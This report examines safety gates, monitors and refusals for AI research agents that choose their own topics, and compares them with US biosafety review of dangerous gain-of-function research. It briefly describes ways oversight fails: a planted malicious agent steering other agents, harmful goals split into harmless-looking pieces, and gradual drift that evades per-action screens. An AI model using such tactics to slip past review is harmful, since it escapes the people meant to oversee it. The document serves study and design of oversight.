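# Safety gates for AI research agents that choose their own research directions

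## What is a research agent that picks its own topics, and what is a safety gate?

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps by itself, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. It repeats a cycle called the research loop, in which it proposes an idea, runs experiments, writes up and reviews the results, and uses them to form the next idea. A safety gate is a check that the loop must pass before its next step, and it can stop the work, change it or escalate it to someone with more authority. The people who build, fund and host these agents must decide where in the loop to put gates and who should run them. These decisions are hardest when the agent also chooses what to study, because nobody has seen the topic in advance.

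*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these systems back two decades to the "Robot Scientist", which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. Its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Today's agents run on large language models and work on a far wider range of problems. The paper calls a system an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a human, chooses the next action in at least one stage of research. By that definition, an agent can run experiments fully autonomously without having any influence over their subject.

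### One turn of the loop

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners in Britain and Canada, can carry out the whole research process once a person names a subfield. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) confine it to machine learning, where experiments usually happen entirely on a computer.

It begins by building an archive of research directions. For each one, it writes a title, an explanation of why the idea is worth pursuing, and a plan of experiments. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and discards any idea that is too similar to published work. The archive is probably the easiest part of the loop for a safety reviewer to read because it is short and in ordinary prose, and at this stage no experiment has run.

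The experiments come in two variants. In one, humans supply starter code that reproduces a known result, and the system works through its plan in order. In the other, the system writes its own code and explores many versions in a branching search with four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove one part of a method to see what that part contributed). Each later stage starts from the best version from the stage before. The experiments produce code, results and plots. After each one, the system also writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, which it uses for later planning and for the paper. A reviewer could compare these notes with the original plan to see where the work changed direction.

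The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches for citations over 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each citation. An Automated Reviewer then produces five reviews of the manuscript and a final decision based on all five. It outputs scores (soundness, presentation, contribution, overall merit, and the reviewer's confidence), a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict of accept or reject. On papers from 2025, which could not have been in the underlying model's training data, the verdicts reached a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in a 2021 consistency study.

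The AI Scientist already contains two checks that work like gates, one that discards ideas and one that rejects papers. They test for novelty and quality but not for hazard, and a dangerous idea can be both new and well executed.

A reviewer might also want the trajectory, the whole sequence of ideas, tool calls and results in a project, but outsiders seldom get it. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The developer can log everything as it happens, so a check inside the loop can use much better evidence than one that starts from the finished paper.

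### Who chooses the question

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees get more freedom as they gain experience. A newcomer gets a task ("The export button isn't working, please fix it"), a more experienced colleague gets a goal, and the most senior people decide which problems to work on. Research agents vary in much the same way, from those that are given a task to those that choose their own problems.

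At the most constrained end, a human supplies the question. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that receives one published paper with its code, looks for the paper's limitations and tries to improve on its method. Anyone who reads that published paper beforehand knows roughly where the work will go. An agent can still have a lot of freedom when the question is fixed. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, humans chose the problem (whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rubric, and a team of Claude agents designed every experiment. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative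 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

The AI Scientist chooses more of its own direction, since a human gives it only a field. In its best-known test, the team prompted it with the broad theme of a conference workshop, the limitations of deep learning, and it came up with the ideas. A reviewer could have approved or forbidden the field at the start, but not the ideas, because they did not exist yet.

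The most autonomous agents set their own agenda and use each result to choose the next question. This removes the point at which research is normally reviewed. A scientist who wants to do something risky first writes a proposal, which a funder, ethics board or safety committee reads. That review needs a document, a named person responsible for it, and a pause before the work starts. For the AI Scientist study, Yamada and colleagues obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board and permission from the conference, and they decided beforehand to withdraw every machine-written paper after review. But this kind of approval covers the experiment the humans designed, which was to submit machine-written papers to human reviewers. It does not assess each idea the agent goes on to generate. An agent that follows its own results for a month may end up on a topic that nobody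 proposed at the start and no committee reviewed.

The AI Scientist writes a plan for every idea, and a committee could read those plans, which is why gates are feasible. But the system goes straight from plan to experiment unless someone builds in a stop for review. In the workshop test, the team picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, but they were selecting for quality rather than safety. Yamada and colleagues point out that the same papers would have appeared without this selection, only among more papers and at a higher total cost. Selection of this kind saves money while computing is expensive, so people may no longer do it once computing is cheap.

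Self-direction may also make the research worse. Miyai and colleagues argue that agents without a specific goal tend to produce undirected findings of little scientific value. An automated reviewer gave their agent's papers an average of 5.75, against 2.75 for the version of The AI Scientist that starts from a general idea and 3.25 for a system that starts from 15 to 20 existing papers. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a narrow starting point, because their agent also used a newer coding tool that could handle larger programs. Still, for now developers have a self-interested reason, apart from safety, to let humans choose the research question.

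### Gates, monitors and refusals

Anthropic's internal platform has both a gate and a monitor. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story of 17 September 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. A screen checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it is a gate because it can block the action. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocked actions.

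A monitor watches work in progress and raises warnings, but it is a gate only if it can also halt the work. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a monitor that reads the agents' transcripts after the fact. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Classifiers and a first review narrow these down, largely by removing false alarms, which are harmless steps that a check has flagged or stopped. About 50 of the most serious transcripts go to humans, and the agent has already acted by the time a person reads one.

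Neither figure is enough to judge how well the checks work. A low block rate is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and a lax screen. A screen on individual actions can catch a command that would delete a database, but it is less likely to catch a project that should never have started if every command in the project looks routine.

Refusal is different from both because it happens inside the model, which has been trained to decline certain requests. No second party checks the work, so refusal protects only against dangers the model itself recognises. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin et al., 2024) listed poor awareness of risk in long-term plans among the weaknesses of scientific agents, though models have improved a great deal since. Refusal also normally responds to someone else's request, and an agent that sets its own agenda receives none. It would have to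 reject its own idea using the same judgement that produced it.

The names that developers give their checks do not always follow these distinctions. SafeScientist, an AI scientist system with added safety checks, has a component called the Prompt Monitor that sorts a user's instruction into pass, warning or reject (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeScientist*). The "warning" label lets through research that is risky but still worth exploring. A rejection ends the task, so the Prompt Monitor is a gate despite its name. It checks the user's instruction before the agent has had any ideas, so it never checks a topic that the agent thinks of later.

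Some systems have an obvious place for a safety gate but do little checking there. The coding agent in Jr. AI Scientist is allowed to read and write files but not to run programs. When it finishes a script, the surrounding system runs the script automatically. A safety check would fit just before that run.

### Where the danger comes from

Tang and colleagues sorted the risks of scientific agents partly by what the user intends: direct malice, indirect malice, or an honest aim with unintended consequences. They saw the danger as spread across chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational work and emerging technologies. Zhu and colleagues extended the sorting by intent to four sources of risk, which they used to build a set of test tasks:

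- Open malice: the user asks outright for something harmful.
- Concealed malice: the user hides a harmful aim behind academic, fictional or problem-solving language.
- Unintended harm: the user means well, but the task may have bad consequences.
- Intrinsically risky work: the task has a neutral purpose, but carrying it out is hazardous, for instance because it involves contact with infectious patients.

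Unintended harm and intrinsically risky work can both occur without a malicious user. The distinction between them is slight, depending on whether the harm lies in the outcome or in the work itself, and Tang and colleagues grouped them under one heading. It matters more for the design of a gate that neither involves bad intent to detect. SafeScientist's prompt check, for example, assesses the intent behind an instruction and scans for known attack patterns and 17 categories of risk. When the user is honest, only the risk categories help, and the check has to recognise danger from the science itself.

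Zhu and colleagues' test set has 240 research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific domains and four risk sources. Two of the risk sources involve no malice, and they account for 120 of the tasks. Even those begin with a prompt that states the task, so they can show whether an agent notices danger in an assigned topic, which is not quite the same as noticing danger in one it chose itself.

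Malice can also be present when the user is honest. Several AI agents may discuss an idea before anyone tests it, and Zhu and colleagues planted a malicious agent in such a discussion to see whether it could steer the others. Tang and colleagues describe users who divide a harmful goal into harmless-looking pieces. An agent that follows its own results could put together similar pieces without anyone intending it. This is called drift, a gradual movement toward a hazardous area through steps that each look acceptable.

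### How far self-direction has gone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (a September 2026 post). Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. KSL puts the share at 1% in March, and 吕 puts it at under 1% in February; either way, the rise took about half a year. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

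Anthropic judged whether AI "led" work using a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and "AI leads" is the second-highest level. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) says the shift to that level means AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. 吕 reports a more modest definition, in which a human sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from end to end, and humans supervise, check and make the final decision. Anthropic gives the example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer passes Claude the report with an instruction to fix it, and Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, reruns the pipeline and writes an explanation. On that reading, the 26% measures how much work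 Claude carries through once it has a goal, not the share of topics it chose. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

Outside evidence points to fast progress on work that somebody else has specified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in early September.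 According to 吕, deciding what to do was still the weakest part, and tasks longer than four hours needed frequent human intervention.

Ding and colleagues found nine published systems that close the research loop on their own. Seven of them repeat the cycle mechanically, and the only evidence for an eighth is its developers' own account. Only one used an outside measurement to confirm results inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. Confirmation matters because an agent that bases its next question on an unconfirmed result may be building on a mistake.

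AI models are getting better at judging what to do next, however. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models because it includes only moments where the human had chosen badly, and Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. But a research project is largely a series of such steps, so an agent that chooses them well enough for people to leave it alone can end up far from its assigned question before anyone formally lets it choose a topic.

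## How do human institutions stop dangerous research?

Biology has a well-developed system for stopping dangerous research before it starts. American universities have sent certain experiments to a safety committee for about half a century, and since 2012 federal funders have also looked for research whose results someone could misuse. The people who run this system have long struggled with vague definitions and unforeseen results, and a gate for research agents will face both problems.

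### Fifty years of rules

Nearly 50 years ago, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes these guidelines as the basis of the biosafety framework for much of today's research. An institution that follows them must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews the safety of laboratory work with biological hazards. An IBC mainly guards against accidents, such as an infected worker or an escaped organism.

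Deliberate misuse needed different rules, which cover dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate life sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The US government adopted a DURC policy for federal agencies in 2012, amid a dispute over whether journals should publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu, and another for research institutions in 2014. In October 2014 it temporarily stopped funding some virus research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a Wisconsin influenza virologist, said in NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way. In 2017 the government issued guidance to federal departments on how to review work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

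A federal advisory board wanted reviewers to look beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, because Covid kills a small share of the people it infects and still devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). A new policy in May 2024 merged the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to NIH's notice to researchers. More experiments would need special review, although the final version was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules for over a decade, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

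About a year after that policy's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed NIH and other funders to pause or review projects that might make pathogens more dangerous. Three days later, Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told NIH's own scientists that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend projects. The White House science office approved a replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later.

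Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science and called for flexible oversight. The government has changed its rules fairly readily, issuing new ones in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026. But a university that built its procedures around the 2024 policy had to start again about two years later.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Earlier policies had mostly asked for extra review of risky work. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research with a biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin, is DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these seven outcomes:

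1. The agent does more harm.
2. Immunity or a vaccine works less well against it.
3. The agent resists treatments or preventive measures, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. The agent can infect different hosts or different tissues.
6. A human, animal or plant population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

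The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and heavy trade losses in agriculture. Many harmless experiments change an organism in one of the seven ways, so this second condition is a major reason the ban does not cover ordinary biology.

The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth. No government had yet banned such research by law, and some scientists think a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report.

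The policy judges research by its likely outcome and contains no list of dangerous agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, contrasts this with earlier frameworks, which relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Anyone can check whether an organism is on a list, but a list misses new organisms and familiar ones that an experiment makes dangerous. Judging by likely outcome covers these cases, but somebody has to predict the outcome, and two competent people may predict differently.

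Potential DGOF is a wider category than the banned DGOF, and covers research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. A federal agency may fund such research only after a review confirms that it is not actually DGOF. According to the U.S. Government, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy has no similar definition of "substantial risk", although that phrase separates the projects an agency may fund from those it may not.

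### One project, from proposal to laboratory

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants to find out why a standard antibiotic fails in some patients. Her work could make bacteria more resistant, the third outcome on the list, even though she doesn't intend it to. She is the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is accountable for it to the university and the funder.

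Before she applies for federal money, she must decide whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm her decision in writing. She has to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological and physical ones. She concludes that the project is potential DGOF because there is a real chance of a resistant strain, which could do serious harm if it spread.

She then goes to the university's institutional review entity (IRE), the panel that assesses the risks and benefits of potentially dangerous life sciences research. The panel must have at least five members with enough expertise to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest with it. The government encourages universities to include local residents and members of the IBC on the panel. The PI and the panel do an initial risk-benefit analysis together, so she helps write the assessment of her own project.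 A university official who is the contact for DGOF matters also certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

The proposal now goes to the funding agency. If the agency is seriously considering it, the PI and the IRE prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. It must also add safeguards, such as stronger cybersecurity or limits on who can enter the laboratory and handle materials.

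An independent federal review body reads the assessment and the plan. A single body is to serve the whole government, with experts in fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It aims to finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can request a review within 30 days for a declared health or farming emergency or a matter critical to national security. The body makes a recommendation to the agency, which then decides.

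If the agency funds the project, the PI must follow the plan, and the IRE checks at least once a year that she is following it and that the safeguards are still suitable. A project can change a great deal in a year, so she must also keep evaluating the work herself. When the danger increases, she should halt the research and tell the IRE, the university's DGOF contact and the funder. If the work may have become DGOF, she must halt it immediately and notify all three within 24 hours. This gate, which the PI operates herself, is the policy's main protection against drift.

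If the PI answers no at the beginning, the project takes a much shorter route. The university must still confirm that she evaluated the proposal correctly, and the funding agency must look for dangerous projects that PIs have missed. If neither objects, the project goes to neither the IRE nor the federal review body. That body may audit a random selection of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. A wrong answer therefore has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit in a given year, and the policy would allow the body to do no audits at all.

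A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer may lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A researcher who fails to recognise and report DGOF research she did not anticipate faces the same maximum penalty. Her university may also lose funding. These penalties give cautious researchers a reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid topics where they might miss something.

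The ban applies to federal money and does not make the research illegal. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work every year. The U.S. Government strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to do the same but does not require it. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Purely computational research is also exempt in most cases.

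In early December 2026, most of this procedure still lacked the instructions needed to carry it out. Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November, while universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their IREs. (虎嗅网 gives 26 October for the review body, which is 90 days from publication.) According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had flagged as potential DGOF would remain paused until it established its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the pause as in force in September, and NIH had apparently not published the guidance by early December. So these projects have been paused without the case-by-case review that the policy describes.

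### What a biosafety committee does

The microbiologist may also need approval from her university's IBC. The IBC asks whether the laboratory can do the work without infecting anyone or releasing an organism, while the IRE asks whether the research could produce something dangerous to society. IBC approval alone is not enough, because a laboratory with excellent containment can still produce a result that somebody could misuse.

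At present the IBC's federal duties cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA that scientists have combined or made). This leaves a surprising gap, because a laboratory can work with a natural pathogen that is more dangerous than many engineered organisms. In August 2026 NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that would cover both. NIH (2026) set out the main changes in a table for institutions, and these are the ones that would most affect an IBC:

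| | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Laboratory biomedical research with any biohazard that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens and toxins |
| Who can approve a project | The committee as a whole | One member or a small group for listed types of work, the committee for the rest |
| Lower containment | NIH must approve every request | NIH approves first requests for the two highest-risk groups of agents, and the IBC approves requests for the group below |
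| Accidents | The institution reports significant ones to NIH, and the public can request the reports | The institution posts all reports online and sends the more serious ones to NIH |
| Commitment to NIH | The institution registers its IBC and updates the details yearly | A senior official signs an assurance, which NIH approves for four years |
| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need IBC approval | Outside the policy |

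The draft would widen the range of research an IBC must review but let it give each low-risk project less attention. For example, a single member could approve work with well-understood cell lines, leaving the full committee more time for dangerous pathogens. This only works if somebody sorts the projects correctly at the start, because an experiment that only looks routine on the form would also get the lighter review.

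The two sets of rules would also treat plant diseases differently. The draft biosafety policy does not cover a plant disease that cannot harm people, but the July policy covers agents that threaten crops. An IRE might therefore have to assess a project that the IBC has no federal duty to review.

The draft would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH funding, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after it publishes the final version. NIH also asked whether the proposed scope leaves gaps, and how to encourage institutions that the rules wouldn't cover to follow them.

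### How well human review has worked

Outsiders can't easily judge how many dangerous projects these reviews have stopped. Lipsitch was pleased with much of the 2024 policy, but Zimmer and Mueller reported that he was disappointed the government would not give the public detailed information about risky research. Successful review may also leave no public record, because a researcher who expects trouble from a committee can change or drop the project before anyone else sees a proposal. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from cases where something went wrong or people disagreed.

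In 2022, Boston University and NIH disagreed about whether the university's scientists had needed government permission for an experiment on an altered Covid virus in mice. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, while news reports claimed that the team had created a deadly new strain. The altered virus was less lethal than the original, but that does not show that the university was right to go ahead without permission, because a review before the experiment has to judge what might happen. The case does suggest that the rules were unclear about when a university had to ask. If an experienced research university and its funder can disagree about that, an experiment may never be reviewed.

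U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an earlier case in which NIH managers learned of an important step only after it had happened. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and its headline reflects its own reading of the emails. The case involved a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with Chinese scientists on bat coronaviruses. In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth revealed that its partners had already made altered viruses, and it proposed further experiments with them. NIH managers sent the proposed experiments to an internal committee, which had to decide whether they counted as gain-of-function research. The 2026 policy's duty to halt and report is supposed to prevent such late disclosure, provided that the researcher recognises the danger.

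The best evidence on consistency comes from the 2025 executive order. The NIH director's office asked the agency's infectious disease institute to identify projects that might be DGOF. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the staff did so but then "inappropriately" decided which projects were really DGOF and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

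Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, gives a less favourable account. Citing the *Washington Post*, it reported that Memoli overrode NIH reviewers and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe. By its count, NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and Memoli identified another 172 for possible suspension.

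The two accounts are largely compatible. The staff tried to establish which projects were DGOF, while Memoli wanted every project that could be. This difference may account for about a quarter of the suspended awards, based on Treatment Action Group's figures. It shows how strongly the result depends on the question. It doesn't measure how often two university committees would agree, because they would at least be trying to answer the same question. A broad first search is a sensible way to avoid missing dangerous projects, as long as a closer review follows soon and releases the harmless ones.

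Many of these projects may well be false alarms. Treatment Action Group found that 12 of the tuberculosis awards were listed because of the outcome concerning resistance to treatment or evasion of detection. Most of the suspended studies examined how the bacterium already resists drugs, survives treatment or avoids the immune system, and some tried to weaken it. All had passed peer review and complied with existing rules on biological hazards. 虎嗅网 notes that scientists do not usually regard tuberculosis as a likely cause of a dangerous epidemic, because antibiotics can treat it and it spreads slowly. It also reports that NIH stopped some antibody studies that involved no direct work with a pathogen.

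It is still reasonable to look closely at some of the tuberculosis work, because the disease kills more than a million people a year and a strain that resisted more drugs would be a serious danger. But a reviewer would need to examine the individual experiments to know whether any of them risked creating such a strain. NIH said in the summer of 2026 that 40 projects from the previous year would stay paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. A pause of more than a year can end a project even if the concern was a false alarm, whereas a few weeks would only be an inconvenience.

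In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter protesting the suspensions, arguing that the affected research was already subject to a high level of review. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody had been checking these projects, but a weaker defence of the projects themselves, since the earlier reviewers may have applied a different test from the one in the order.

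### The argument over the 2026 policy

In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office describes the new policy as a single clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" policies. Having one document and one federal review body is simpler, but the standard is still quite subjective because somebody must decide what counts as a substantial risk and how much harm is significant. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which also requires judgement.

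NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess the safety of their own projects, 虎嗅网 reports. This independence is probably the policy's most useful change, because an agency that likes a project has an interest in finding it safe and a separate body does not. But the agencies set up the new body, it can only recommend, and apart from audits it sees only the projects that a PI, a university or an agency has identified. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya also welcomed the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research.

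Some researchers who want stricter controls are uneasy about this version. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. After the policy appeared, he said that the possible ways to implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Much depends on the missing guidance, because a generous reader could decide that very few experiments carry a substantial risk of disaster, while a strict one could find a potential danger in a large part of microbiology.

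Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, is much more hostile to the policy. She told *Science* that she thought its purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. Her claim about motive is hard to test, and the U.S. Government expressly allows work on essential medical products and countermeasures. But the policy could discourage research even if nobody intended it to. A university lawyer who reads the penalties may advise a scientist to choose another topic, and federal reviewers would never hear of the project.

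Gronvall also points out that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Yet PIs have to make this kind of prediction in the written determination at the start. They can halt the work later if they see something unexpected, but by then the dangerous organism or result may already exist. A strict rule at the start avoids some of these surprises but also stops a lot of harmless work, while a lenient one relies heavily on the researcher to notice the danger in time.

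ASM objects to the ban more than to the review. The society warns that ending these broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. That would reduce the risk of accidents but would do little to prevent the misuse of published results. Segal also told *Science* that the policy's instructions for weighing risks against benefits were too broad and could confuse researchers.

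Infection control professionals are divided too. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Vangie Dennis describes the decision to end funding as an attempt to reduce risk while still supporting science. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asks what gap a new committee would fill and who would choose its members. The government has promised to publish the members' names and an annual report of the committee's recommendations, with sensitive details removed. The reports would not cover projects that nobody submitted for review.

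## Do those rules cover research done by an AI agent?

The July 2026 policy covers an AI agent's research mainly when a federally funded institution hosts the project and the work leads to plans to create or alter a dangerous organism. It does not prohibit most research done entirely on a computer, and it does not bind companies that take no federal life sciences money. Chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research have no comparable review.

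### From software to the laboratory

Suppose the microbiologist who studies antibiotic resistance hands her question to a research agent. It reads the literature, analyses bacterial genomes and designs altered strains, all in software. The U.S. Government does not prohibit this unless the work involves an entity of concern, which is roughly a foreign country, institution or person that the government treats as a security risk. Its exemption covers all other purely computational research, including the design of "novel forms of biological agents", however dangerous the design is.

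The exemption may be narrower than it looks, because it lifts the prohibition but not the university's duty to evaluate all its life sciences research, which the policy defines to include genomics and bioinformatics. The microbiologist would probably still have to decide whether the agent's project could be DGOF, although she could reasonably answer no while nobody plans to make anything. It is also unclear whether a university that does only computational biology needs an IRE. According to CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, one part of the policy requires an IRE only where research has the potential for DGOF, but another requires one wherever there is federal life sciences funding.

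The policy applies in full once a proposal "includes plans to create or modify" an organism in a way that would be DGOF or potential DGOF, even if software produced the design. With human researchers this point is fairly easy to identify, because somebody writes a plan and asks for money or materials. An agent connected to laboratory equipment could send its design straight to a machine. The PI must also evaluate ongoing work, so she should halt the project before that happens, but the policy requires no check when the agent sends the design. She would have to add one, for instance by making the agent write a plan and wait for approval.

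The handover from digital design to physical work may also cross borders. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots in a commercial "cloud laboratory" carry it out in another. It found that screening between the two steps was still largely voluntary. Suppliers of synthetic DNA might catch some dangerous orders, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares efforts in the United States, Britain, the EU and New Zealand to make them check.

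There is a good case for the exemption. No organism can escape from a computer, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that broadly suppressing these capabilities could hold back medicine and defensive research. But a finished design is information that someone else could use. Elsewhere in the policy, the U.S. Government counts an "information hazard" among the serious consequences that can make research DGOF. A laboratory result can therefore bring a project under the ban because of what readers might do with it, while an equally informative result from software usually can't. This inconsistency matters more as AI helps more people turn a design into an organism.

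### The person who answers for the agent

The policy defines a PI as a "senior or key person" who seeks or receives federal research money. The PI must name the project's key personnel, the individuals who contribute "in a substantive, measurable way" to its science. An agent that chose the experiments would contribute that much, but it is not an individual with an employer and outside income to disclose. The policy does not require the PI to tell reviewers that an agent will choose the experiments.

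The microbiologist therefore remains the PI and is responsible for the research, even if the agent picked the direction. But she may not know enough to do the job. When she signs the attestation, she is supposed to understand where the research is going, and a self-directed agent may not have chosen its later topics yet. She can honestly attest to the first experiments and to any limits she has set, such as which organisms the agent may study and which equipment it may use, but she can only predict what else the agent will choose to do.

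The penalty for failing to recognise unanticipated DGOF research has no exception for a PI who didn't know what her agent was doing. That is harsh, but it gives her a strong reason to restrict the agent and keep good logs.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent, a university sets the question and a cloud laboratory runs the experiment. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list who is responsible for an autonomous decision among the field's unsolved problems. A company that runs an agent entirely on its own money has no PI under the policy, because the definition depends on federal funding.

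Clearer rules would make the PI's job easier. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated". They want PIs to classify new pathogen data before collecting it, using objective categories and ideally a simple tool, and a committee to check the classification. An agent's software could apply such categories automatically, but the July policy's test of likely consequences is harder to automate.

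### Slow reviews and fast loops

If each cycle of the research loop takes six hours, an agent can complete 360 cycles during a 90-day federal review and 1,460 between annual checks. Experiments with living cells usually take longer, so agents outpace review most in computational work, where the policy applies least. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also cite a study of agents in commercial use, which found that most ran only a handful of steps before a human intervened. But developers are trying to reduce how often humans need to intervene.

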